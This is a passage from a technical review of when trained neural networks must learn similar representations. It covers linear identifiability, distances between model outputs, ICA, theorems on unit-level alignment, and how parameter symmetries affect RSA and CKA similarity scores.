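A similarity score measures how closely two trained networks agree, but it cannot show whether they had to agree. That depends on *identifiability*, the degree to which a model's outputs or training objective determine its representation, up to a stated class of maps. For example, if a representation is identifiable up to linear maps, any two training runs that reach the same outputs have representations that differ only by a linear map. Researchers have proved such results for the last layer, earlier layers and individual units. Proofs of closer agreement require more assumptions about the networks.

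### Equal outputs fix the last layer up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic theorem for a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models. Such a model turns an input x into an *embedding* f(x), its last-layer representation, and has an *unembedding* vector g(y) for every possible label y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model's probability for a label is

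p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all labels y′

Now suppose that a second model, with embeddings f′ and unembeddings g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Choose a reference label y₀. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. If the embeddings have d dimensions, we can write this equation for d different labels and collect the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a square matrix U. The d equations become Uᵀf(x) = U′ᵀf′(x). When U and U′ are invertible, it follows that

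f(x) = M f′(x), with M = (Uᵀ)⁻¹U′ᵀ

g(y) − g(y₀) = (Mᵀ)⁻¹(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

The same matrix M works for every input. Embeddings and unembeddings transform in opposite ways, just as steering directions and probes did between the toy networks A and C. If A's two units were a last layer, C could produce the same outputs as A by making the first coordinate of every unembedding a tenth as large as in A. B could match A's outputs by rotating the unembeddings. D could not match them, because it merges inputs 2 and 4. Equal outputs guarantee agreement up to a linear map, but not the same geometry or units.

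One of the theorem's conditions, called the *diversity condition*, is that U must be invertible. The differences between unembeddings must span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 labels. Language models have more than enough labels. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. Many classifiers do not meet the condition. The ten-category classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared had 64 units in the next-to-last layer, but ten unembeddings have at most nine independent differences. Even identical outputs would force two of these networks to agree along at most nine directions, which is close to the roughly ten dimensions on which the networks' similarity matrices acted alike.

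The two models also need embeddings of the same width, although everything before the last layer can differ. Their probabilities must match for every label, however unlikely, on every input the data can contain. Real training runs never achieve this, so the theorem describes the limit of unlimited data and perfect training.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained models approach that limit. They first used an artificial task with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, in which the networks could represent the true labelling exactly. The mean canonical correlation between two training runs reached its maximum after about 4,000 steps. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, to predict which lower half of an image went with a given upper half. Linear similarity between runs increased with longer training, more data, and wider hidden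 layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

The paper also compares four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences, using SVCCA with 16 to 768 principal components. The last layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. It isn't a strict test, because the models' embeddings have different widths and SVCCA discards the low-variance directions, where disagreement would be easiest to miss.

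### Nearly equal outputs guarantee much less

Since real models never have equal outputs, it matters whether nearly equal outputs give nearly the same representation. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ), summed over labels and averaged over inputs

Training a classifier or language model on the standard loss amounts to minimizing its KL divergence from the true probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings.

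The proof constructs such a pair of models. In the first, all unembeddings have the same length and point in different directions, and each input's embedding is closest in angle to the unembedding of its most likely label. The second model permutes the unembeddings among the labels. Each embedding moves with its most likely label, keeping its length and its angle to that label's unembedding.

An example with five labels shows why this works. Suppose a model places the unembeddings for cat, dog, horse, ship and truck around a circle in that order, 72 degrees apart, and every picture's embedding has length 1 and points straight at its label. A second model uses the order cat, horse, truck, dog, ship. If the unembeddings have length 3, the first model assigns a cat picture probabilities of 79% for cat, 10% each for dog and truck, and 0.3% each for horse and ship. The second model also gives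 79% for cat, but gives 10% each for horse and ship and 0.3% each for dog and truck. The KL divergence between the models is 0.65. If we lengthen the unembeddings to 9, both models give 99.6% for cat, and the divergence falls to 0.04. At length 18 it is about 0.0002. The embeddings stay the same throughout. With equal numbers of pictures per label, every canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings is exactly zero, so a linear map cannot predict anything about one set from the other.

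Nielsen and colleagues simulated the construction and got much the same result. As the unembeddings grew from length 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. The two models disagree only about which wrong labels are more likely. KL divergence weights that disagreement by the labels' probability, which is almost zero. The proof of linear identifiability instead uses log probabilities, where the difference between one in a million and one in a billion is as large as that between 50% and 0.05%. So when each training input has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss with entirely dissimilar representations.

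They looked for the same effect in trained networks by fitting classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings to CIFAR-10. Images in the same category clustered together, and some categories, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours varied. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

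This experiment shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. However, the two models' outputs were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, almost as large as the test loss. Two dimensions are also very few for ten categories, because each cluster on a plane has room for only a couple of neighbours. Networks with hundreds of dimensions can place related categories next to each other without this limit.

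### Distances between outputs that do bound the difference

A distance that takes unlikely labels seriously can rule out the permuted models. Nielsen and colleagues proposed the *log-likelihood variance distance*. For each label y, they compute how much log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) varies across inputs, and call its standard deviation ψ(y). One of the main terms of the distance is then

the largest value, over labels y, of the standard deviation across inputs of [ log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y) ]

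Other terms do the same for the reference label and swap the roles of inputs and labels, and two terms with tiny weights make the result a proper distance. In the simulation with permuted labels, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

They proved that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' d-dimensional representations is at most 2dε. To measure dissimilarity, they multiply each embedding by its own model's Uᵀ, which removes any difference that the linear identifiability theorem allows. They then standardize the coordinates and subtract the average covariance between the best-matched directions from one. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768. The distance for the CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55, far above that limit.

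Networks may nevertheless become more similar long before the bound applies. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to sort points on a plane into wedge-shaped classes, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. In wider networks, the distance between outputs and the dissimilarity between representations were both smaller on average and varied less from run to run. The proofs do not explain this trend, which suggests that training favours some of the many low-loss solutions, and does so more strongly in wide networks.

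A simpler distance gives a cleaner guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' *logits*, the numbers f(x)·g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities, after subtracting their average over labels. The *logit distance* D is the root mean squared difference between the two models' lists of logits, and

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

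Here μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. If every direction has a substantial effect on the logits, a small D means the embeddings must be nearly linear maps of each other, but if even one has very little effect, the bound is useless.

The 2026 paper also shows that if neither model ever gives a label a probability below τ, D² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of one millionth would guarantee, at best, only that D² is below about 23. The paper shows that this dependence on τ is close to the best possible for a divergence of this kind.

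Further experiments tested the difference in *distillation*, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. On an artificial task, every student matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. Students trained to minimize KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.58 with the teacher, compared with 0.999 for students trained on logits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.76, although accuracy differed by only about a percentage point.

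Linear probes were also trained on a set of bird images to read off attributes such as crest colour. Probes on the KL students scored barely above chance, which was 3%, while probes on the best logit students came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. A network can therefore copy another's decisions without making the same properties linearly readable. However, these students are not pure cases of the KL counterexample, because the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence on both the artificial task and the bird images. Part of their advantage may be that their loss was easier to minimize.

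### Earlier layers agree up to rotation if later ones preserve distance

All the results so far concern the last layer's representation, which a linear map turns into logits. Earlier layers reach the output through nonlinear functions, which could in principle undo almost any distortion. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) limits this freedom by assuming that the later layers barely distort distances. The paper divides a network into an encoder f, which produces the representation being studied, and a decoder g, which contains everything after it. It assumes that the decoder never stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by more than a factor of 1 + L.

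Suppose that two trained networks produce the same outputs. One can then take a representation in the first network, apply that network's decoder, and run the second network's decoder backwards to reach the second network's representation of the same input. Each decoder changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the combined map changes them by at most (1 + L)². A theorem in geometry shows that a map which nearly preserves all distances must lie close to one that preserves them exactly, and the only maps of that kind are rotations, reflections and shifts. The two representations therefore agree up to such a rigid map, with an error of at most

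c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between any two representations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The theorem is an important extension, but it guarantees little in practice. In three dimensions the constant c is already about 18.8, so the error bound falls below Δ, the width of the whole representation, only if L is less than about 0.0014. This means the decoder may distort distances by no more than about 0.14%. The proof also requires a smooth decoder that never maps two different representations to the same output, whereas a ReLU can map many to one. Finally, the representations must fill a region without gaps, so that every point on the line between two representations could represent an input. Classifiers that sort images into separate clusters do not meet this condition.

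Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about distances is hard to check, so they test its consequences instead. They trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits, and varied the activation function from a ReLU to a straight line. As the decoders came closer to preserving distances, the average mismatch after the best rigid alignment fell towards zero. This happened even with imperfect reconstructions, which suggests that the relationship holds well outside the range where the bound is informative.

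### How independent component analysis recovers shared axes

Agreement up to rotation leaves the axes undetermined. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) can determine them from the data. It first *whitens* the representation, transforming it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If two representations differ by any linear map, they differ only by a rotation or reflection after whitening. ICA then finds the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible, which tends to make them statistically independent. If that optimum is well defined, ICA produces the same coordinates for both representations, apart from order and signs.

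In toy network B, the two units' responses are independent, because all four combinations of positive and negative occur once. In A they are dependent, because each unit outputs zero whenever the other responds. ICA therefore leaves B's axes unchanged and rotates A's by 45 degrees, so that they match B's. It gives the same result for C, because whitening undoes the tenfold stretch. ICA thus finds the same two axes in all three networks without comparing them, but these are the native axes only in B, so shared axes found this way do not justify conclusions about single units.

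Nelson and colleagues prove that the procedure is stable under small mismatches. If two representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, their ICA coordinates agree up to order and sign with an error of Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the variances of the representation and on the measure of non-Gaussianity. The proof assumes that the optimum is unique and sharp. A Gaussian cloud violates this assumption because it looks the same from every angle after whitening, so no rotation is best.

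They measured these kinds of agreement in independently trained pairs of existing models: Pythia-160M (a small language model), masked autoencoders (which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image), and ResNet-18 (an image classifier). The table shows the average distance between matching representations after each type of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

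| Model pair | Reordering and sign changes | Rotation and uniform scaling | Any linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoder, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoder, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

In every pair, a rotation matches the representations much better than reordering the axes does, so the native axes do not simply line up. ICA achieves between 25% (Pythia) and 59% (the first pair of masked autoencoders) of that improvement, without using any information about which representations belong together.

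The size of the errors is harder to interpret. Nelson and colleagues fitted and scored the alignments on the same inputs, which favours the linear map because it has the most freedom. Dividing by the largest distance makes any error look small, and the table includes no pair of unrelated representations as a chance baseline. The Pythia and ResNet figures come from the next-to-last layer, where the older theorem about linear maps already applies, so only the masked autoencoders test the new claim about earlier representations. For them, the error after a linear map was less than half the error after a rotation. Some of that gap may come from overfitting, but it may also mean that the representations differ by more than a rotation.

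Like de Varda and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues treat whether networks agree and what they represent as separate questions. They call consistency across training runs *statistical identifiability* and recovery of the factors that generated the data, such as an object's position or colour, *structural identifiability*. Their proof of structural identifiability assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process generating the data nearly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs its inputs perfectly. On four image datasets with known factors, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for keeping the factors in separate coordinates from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialized method. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that several common scores for tests of this kind do not reflect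 what the theory guarantees unless the data and the encoder meet specific conditions.

A test on microscope images of cells suggests that ICA's axes carry useful content. A classifier had to detect whether researchers had disabled a particular gene, in batches of images it had not seen. It used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes could affect its performance. For all six genes, it did better with ICA's axes than with a random rotation of the same whitened representation.

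### When linear agreement forces the units to match

ICA imposes axes on a representation after training, whereas Yamins and Nayebi ask when training itself must produce matching native axes. They call agreement up to a linear map "weak alignment". In "strong alignment", each unit equals a unit in the other network times a constant. They compare units just before the nonlinearity. For ReLU networks, they prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided the network really uses each unit's nonlinearity.

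The argument depends on the kink in the ReLU. A unit's output changes slope abruptly where its pre-activation crosses zero, and this kink carries through to the next layer. If a linear map connects the two networks at that layer, it cannot remove or create kinks, so both networks must have them at the same inputs. If a linear map also connects the earlier layers, the pre-activations of units in both networks are linear functions on the same space, and two such functions that cross zero at the same inputs must be multiples of each other.

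The toy networks A and B agree perfectly before the ReLU but can disagree after it because their axes differ. Suppose A represents some inputs as (1, t), with t rising from slightly below zero to slightly above. A's second unit crosses zero, so its output after the ReLU has a kink at t = 0. B represents the same inputs as (0.71(1 − t), 0.71(1 + t)). Both numbers stay positive, so B's output changes at a constant rate. If A's next layer uses the second unit, the two networks cannot agree there up to a linear map, because no linear map of B's next layer can reproduce the kink.

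A unit counts as *used* if its response crosses zero on some of the task's inputs and its outgoing weights are not all zero. A unit that is always positive behaves like a linear function, and one that is always negative contributes nothing, so neither leaves a kink to match. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task for a given layer as m, the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the same architecture can reach a given loss. If the layer has d units, then

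share of axes that match exactly ≥ m / d

For example, if a task needs 768 used axes in a layer of 3,072 units, at least a quarter of them must match, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the rest.

Exact linear agreement never occurs in practice, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. In this version, the share of approximately matching axes is at least m/d minus a penalty that grows with the square of the linear mismatch at the two layers. As two networks approach linear agreement, the penalty vanishes and the axes that the task requires come to match. The penalty includes a constant that Yamins and Nayebi prove exists but do not calculate, so nobody can yet use the formula to predict the share of matching units in a particular pair of networks.

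### How agreement spreads to earlier layers

The theorem assumes linear agreement at adjacent layers. A second set of results derives this agreement from agreement at the end of the network. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The name comes from the observation that image networks trained from different seeds have higher linear agreement before each nonlinearity than after it.

Suppose two networks agree up to a linear map at some late layer. Each network computes that layer as a weighted sum of nonlinear functions, one for each unit in the layer before, and the two sums must be equal once the linear map is applied. If neither network has redundant units, such sums are almost never equal unless they contain the same nonlinear functions, so the units in the earlier layer must match one by one. Matching units are a special case of linear agreement, so the same argument applies to each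 earlier layer in turn, towards the input.

"Almost never" allows exceptions. For example, one could insert a block of layers that scrambles its input and then restores it exactly, at a different depth in each of the two networks. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in networks without redundant units, such exceptions either cannot occur or need weights so precisely balanced that a random choice has zero probability of producing them.

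Small mismatches can grow from later layers to earlier ones. In the approximate version, each layer ℓ has a constant L_ℓ that limits how much a mismatch can grow from one layer to the previous one, and the penalty is proportional to the product of the squares of these constants. If every constant were 2, going back ten layers would multiply the penalty by about a million. A useful guarantee for the early layers of a deep network therefore requires either extremely close agreement at the end of the network or layers that hardly amplify mismatches.

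### How plausible the assumptions are

Together, these results seem to show that equal outputs give linear agreement at the last layer, which spreads backwards and forces individual units to match. This argument requires the logits themselves to be close, including those for labels that almost never occur. The KL counterexample shows that two models can have almost the same loss without agreeing linearly at the last layer. It therefore leaves a gap in the argument for Yamins and Nayebi's conclusion that, on hard tasks, performance alone ends up forcing the strictest kind of agreement and the choice of similarity measure hardly matters.

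It is also unclear how much of a layer real tasks require. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in trained networks, partly because language models keep improving as researchers make them larger, which suggests that the models use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, because larger models usually have more layers and training data as well as wider layers, and even if a model uses an additional unit, other good solutions may not need it. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m more directly by removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

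The weakest assumption is probably that networks have no redundant units. Training does not penalize a network for duplicating a unit or spreading one function over several similar units. The assumption rules out the mismatched face units that Li and colleagues imagined. The theorems also do not cover raw RSA and CKA, because copying a unit changes the similarity matrix without adding a new axis. Exceptions that a random choice of weights would never produce might still occur in trained networks, because training does not choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect such exceptions, but they leave both questions open.

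For transformers, the theory predicts matching native axes among the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Attention heads should match as whole components, up to changes inside each head that have no effect outside it. Linear agreement should also spread backwards through the residual stream, but the stream should have no privileged native axes. No nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time, so no kinks fix them in place. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why researchers who compared coordinates of the residual stream in vision transformers did not find shared axes.

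Elhage and colleagues' finding about the residual stream of a language model is consistent with this. They suspected that the Adam optimizer caused it, whereas the theorems cover only what the task requires of every solution. Adam could favour the native axes even where the task does not require them, so two networks trained with the same algorithm might share axes for a reason that these proofs do not cover.

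## Proofs that equal functions can have unequal similarity scores

The theorems about matching units assume that neither network has redundant units. Without that assumption, two networks can compute the same function and still get very low similarity scores. Two networks can also have identical hidden layers and compute different functions.

### A double dissociation in linear networks

*Not all solutions are created equal* proves both possibilities for networks of the form f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the hidden layer. Three tiny networks show how both arise. Their inputs (x₁, x₂) are the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

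| Network | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| E | (x₁, 0) | x₁ |
| F | (x₁, 10x₂) | x₁ |
| G | (x₁, 10x₂) | x₂ |

E and F compute the same function because F's second unit has an output weight of zero. But that unit accounts for 99% of the variance in F's hidden layer, so linear CKA between the two networks is only 0.01. Linear regression predicts E's hidden layer perfectly from F's, but predicts F's from E's with an R² of only 0.01. F and G have identical hidden layers, so they score perfectly on every measure, although their outputs are unrelated.

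The paper works out every setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible error on a given task. If the hidden layer is wide enough, its representation can be almost anything that preserves the directions the task needs. The researchers took a network that sorts items into a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers.

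Solutions with small norms can differ much less. If the weights have the smallest possible sum of squares, the training data determine the similarity matrix completely, and the hidden layer can vary only by a rotation or reflection. The same is true of solutions that minimize the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights, although their similarity matrix is usually different.

In simulations, the type of solution affected the scores more than the function did. On average, R² was only slightly higher between networks with the same function than between those with different functions. It was lowest when a small-norm network was used to predict one with an unconstrained hidden layer, because the unconstrained layer also carried input directions that the task did not need. RSA scores involving an unconstrained network fluctuated as its weights drifted, even though its outputs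 never changed.

Performance on new inputs and robustness to input noise depend only on the product W₂W₁, so neither can favour the small-norm solutions. When the weights are noisy, however, networks with small activations and small output weights lose the least accuracy, because the hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁.

The researchers found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding idle ones didn't change the test error, but the error then rose faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. Duplication did the least harm, because the noise partly averaged out across the copies.

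### The similarity matrix as a sum over units

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They start by writing the similarity matrix as a sum over units. If uⱼ is the column of the activation matrix X that holds unit j's responses, then

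XXᵀ = Σ uⱼuⱼᵀ, summed over all units j

Each term is a table whose entry for two inputs is the product of the unit's responses to them. A change to one unit therefore affects only that unit's term. Researchers have catalogued many ways to change the weights of such a network without changing its function, and Theiss and colleagues prove that all these catalogued changes act on the hidden layer through three operations.

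| Operation | What keeps the function the same | Effect on the similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a unit | Its outgoing weights are zero, or other units cancel its effect | Adds a term uuᵀ |
| Replacing a unit with k copies | The copies divide its outgoing weights among them | Multiplies its term by k |
| Multiplying a unit's response by s | The next layer divides by s | Multiplies its term by s² |

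Adding and duplicating units works with any activation function, unlike free rescaling.

Suppose the two columns of toy network A are the outputs of two hidden units. If we replace the first unit with four copies and give each copy a quarter of the original's outgoing weights, the similarity matrix changes from u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ to 4u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ. The distance between inputs 1 and 3 doubles from 2 to 4, the distance between inputs 2 and 4 stays at 2, and the other four distances grow from 1.41 to 2.24. The distances now have the same order as in network C, so the Spearman RSA score between A and its modified version is 0. Linear CKA is 0.86. Soft matching falls to 0.7 because the first unit has half of the matching weight in A, while its copies have four-fifths in the new layer. Only linear regression is unaffected, with an R² of 1 in both directions.

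### Two solutions to the same problem

Theiss and colleagues illustrate their results with the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. The inputs are the four corners of a square, and the correct label is 1 if the two coordinates have different signs and 0 if they have the same sign. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units each, starting from different random weights. Of these, 296 reached almost zero loss, and their solutions fell into six types. The two most common types account for 171 of the 296 networks. The table shows one network of each of these two types, labeled I and J, in Theiss and colleagues' simplified form.

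| Input | Correct label | Hidden layer of I | Hidden layer of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

Network I responds only to inputs with label 1, and network J only to inputs with label 0. Both produce 0.71 for label 1 and −0.71 for label 0, but the linear CKA between them is 0.2. A linear map from J to I can recover the label but can't distinguish the two label-1 inputs, because J responds to both in the same way.

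I and J agree on the four training inputs but are different functions. At the centre of the square, I outputs −0.71 and J outputs 0.71. The low score could therefore reflect a real difference in function. We can rule this out by changing I's hidden layer without changing its output for any input. If we add nine copies of each of J's units to I, all with outgoing weights of zero, the CKA between I and J rises from 0.2 to 0.99. The CKA between the new and original versions of I falls to 0.3, so the new version scores as much more similar to J than to the original, even though it computes the same function as the original.

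Theiss and colleagues prove that ReLU networks computing the same function can have a range of RSA scores against a fixed reference matrix. The range grows with the width of the hidden layer until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. These limits are generally −1 and 1 if there are no more test inputs than input dimensions, as is common with images. For P test inputs, the range reaches its limits once the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the smallest equivalent network in the catalogue, or 4,949 more for 100 images.

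These proofs show that such networks exist, but training may never produce most of them. Trained networks do not usually have thousands of idle units tuned to match a reference matrix.

### When small weights restore a unique geometry

As in linear networks, choosing the smallest weights can remove the ambiguity. If a ReLU unit has incoming weights w, including its bias, and outgoing weights a, rescaling it by s changes its contribution to the sum of squared weights to

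s²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/s²

This sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, at ‖w‖‖a‖ each. The size of the unit's response is then no longer arbitrary, because it depends on how much the unit contributes to the output. Idle units shrink to zero because they add to the sum without affecting the function. Copies of a unit can remain, but they shrink so that their terms in the similarity matrix add up to what a single unit would contribute.

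Theiss and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, every smallest-weight version of a ReLU network has the same similarity matrix, however wide the layer is. The first condition is that the units that matter for the function can produce it without auxiliary units. The second is that there is only one way to divide the computation between units that respond on opposite sides of the same boundary. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions. I and J still have different geometries because the smallest-weight rule selects one geometry for each function.

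Many training methods include *weight decay*, a penalty on squared weights that pushes networks towards such solutions. However, the theorem describes the exact minimum and does not show that training reaches it.

### Rotating a ring of units

The changes described so far rely on copies and idle units. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that the geometry can also vary when every unit is active and the network has no spare capacity. In the paper's example, the inputs are points on a circle, and four ReLU units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. The angle φ sets the first unit's preferred direction, which determines the other three.

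The table shows the responses to the same four inputs as before, for two values of φ.

| Input | Responses at φ = 0° | Responses at φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

At φ = 0°, each input activates its own unit, so the dot product between any two inputs' responses is zero. For other angles up to 90 degrees, each input activates one unit with strength cos φ and another with strength sin φ, and neighbouring inputs have one active unit in common. Their dot product is therefore

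sin φ cos φ

This dot product rises from 0 to 0.5 as φ goes from 0° to 45°, then falls to 0 at 90°, where the units have exchanged places. Every input's dot product with itself stays at 1. Linear CKA between the networks at 0° and 45° is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

Multiplying each unit's preferred direction by its response and adding the results recovers every input exactly, for every φ. For the input (1, 0) at φ = 45°, this gives 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) = (1, 0).

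Rotating the inputs leaves the similarity matrix unchanged only if it also rotates or reflects the representation. Some architectures guarantee this, but ordinary ReLU layers do not, because rotating the preferred directions changes which units are active. The networks whose preferred directions are rotated by different angles are equally good at any task that treats all directions alike, provided the readout rotates with the units where the task requires it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this holds even with noisy responses, as long as the noise depends on the input only through the units' responses.

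The equivalence does not extend to tasks that single out particular directions. At φ = 0°, a linear probe can separate the two horizontal inputs from the two vertical ones by adding the responses of units 1 and 3 and subtracting those of units 2 and 4. At φ = 45°, the responses to the two horizontal inputs add up to 0.71 on every unit, and so do the responses to the two vertical inputs, so no linear probe can give both horizontal inputs a higher reading than both vertical ones. This one missing distinction accounts for the entire fall in CKA from 1 to 0.82 on these four inputs. The score thus reflects a real difference in what a linear probe can read, even though both networks reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

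Preferring small weights does not determine φ either, because the sum of squared weights is the same at every angle. Theiss and colleagues' uniqueness theorem does not apply because the network computes the identity function, and units with opposite preferred directions cancel each other's kinks. The same cancellation means the weak–strong theorem does not guarantee that the units of two such networks match.

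### Rings in trained networks

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained networks with four hidden units to reconstruct two-dimensional inputs, using weight decay. The units spread out evenly, as in the hand-built example, but the angle differed between runs. When training continued, the angle drifted and the similarity matrix changed with it.

More units reduce the problem if each still responds to half the circle. When the number of units n is a multiple of four, the similarity between neighbouring inputs, as a fraction of an input's similarity with itself, varies over a range of (2/n) tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. However, the variation returns if each unit responds to a narrower range of directions, and training can leave a wide network with only a few distinct preferred directions. In one experiment, noisy training gathered 15 units into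 four groups with the same preferred directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of the 15.

One test used 180 rotated copies of an image of a single handwritten Japanese character. The researchers trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct these images, and most of the reported comparisons concern the networks that ended up with 15 active units. Each unit responded to a limited range of rotations, and the researchers used these ranges to estimate the ring's offset. The similarity between two images 25 degrees apart had a correlation of 0.76 with the size of the offset, while reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.03 with it. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Independently trained networks can therefore perform equally well with different geometries. However, a data set in which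 every rotation of one image is equally common is far more symmetrical than ordinary photographs.

The researchers compared the similarity matrix of each of three standard vision models for rotated images with a copy shifted to a different starting angle. CKA varied with the shift. They present this only as proof that such effects can occur in large models, since object recognition does not treat all orientations alike.

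### Removing redundancy before comparing

Yamins and Nayebi accept that raw RSA and CKA can be low for equivalent networks, and they show that duplicating units alone can drive CKA towards zero. If one version of A has M copies of the first unit and another has M copies of the second, their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), or about 0.2 for ten copies. In their view, though, these differences obscure a *core geometry* that the function determines.

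To recover it, they remove units that have no net effect, merge copies into one unit, and rescale each remaining unit's responses u to length 1. The corrected similarity matrix is the average of uuᵀ/‖u‖² over these units. A, C and the version of A with four copies of its first unit all have the same corrected matrix, so the corrected RSA and CKA scores between them are 1. The correction also removes the units we borrowed from J and added to I.

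Giving every unit equal weight ignores which units matter most. Yamins and Nayebi therefore propose an alternative based on Theiss and colleagues' small-norm rule. One version weights each unit by the size of its responses times the size of its outgoing weights, so units with a large effect on the next layer count more.

They prove that the corrected scores reach 1 under the conditions of their theorem on matching units, because the correction removes the scale factors by which matching units can still differ. To show that a function has only one core, they also need to rule out a second minimal network that computes the same function with different units. Their proof shows that such alternatives are vanishingly rare, but it assumes that no whole family of them exists. They consider this assumption natural for ordinary architectures but acknowledge that it can fail, for instance when some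 weights must be equal.

In the ring, opposite units cancel each other's nonlinear effects, so the correction would remove all four units and leave no core to compare, even though a layer made only of ReLU units needs them to pass the input on. A more practical problem is that trained networks are more likely to contain near-copies of units than exact copies, so someone has to decide when two similar units count as one. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to test whether the correction makes different measures agree better on real models.

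Their other explanation for low raw scores is biased sampling, which mainly affects comparisons with brains. Researchers usually record from a small patch of tissue, where neighbouring cells often respond to similar things. Recording many cells from one patch has the same effect on the similarity matrix as duplicating units. If a layer consists of K patches with unrelated geometries of equal size, the similarity between one patch and the whole layer is 1/√K, or 0.5 for four patches. Recording more cells from the same patch does not help, and no correction can recover the unrecorded patches. A linear map from a complete model to the recorded patch can still be exact, which may explain why regression and RSA sometimes rank models differently.

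### What a low score can show

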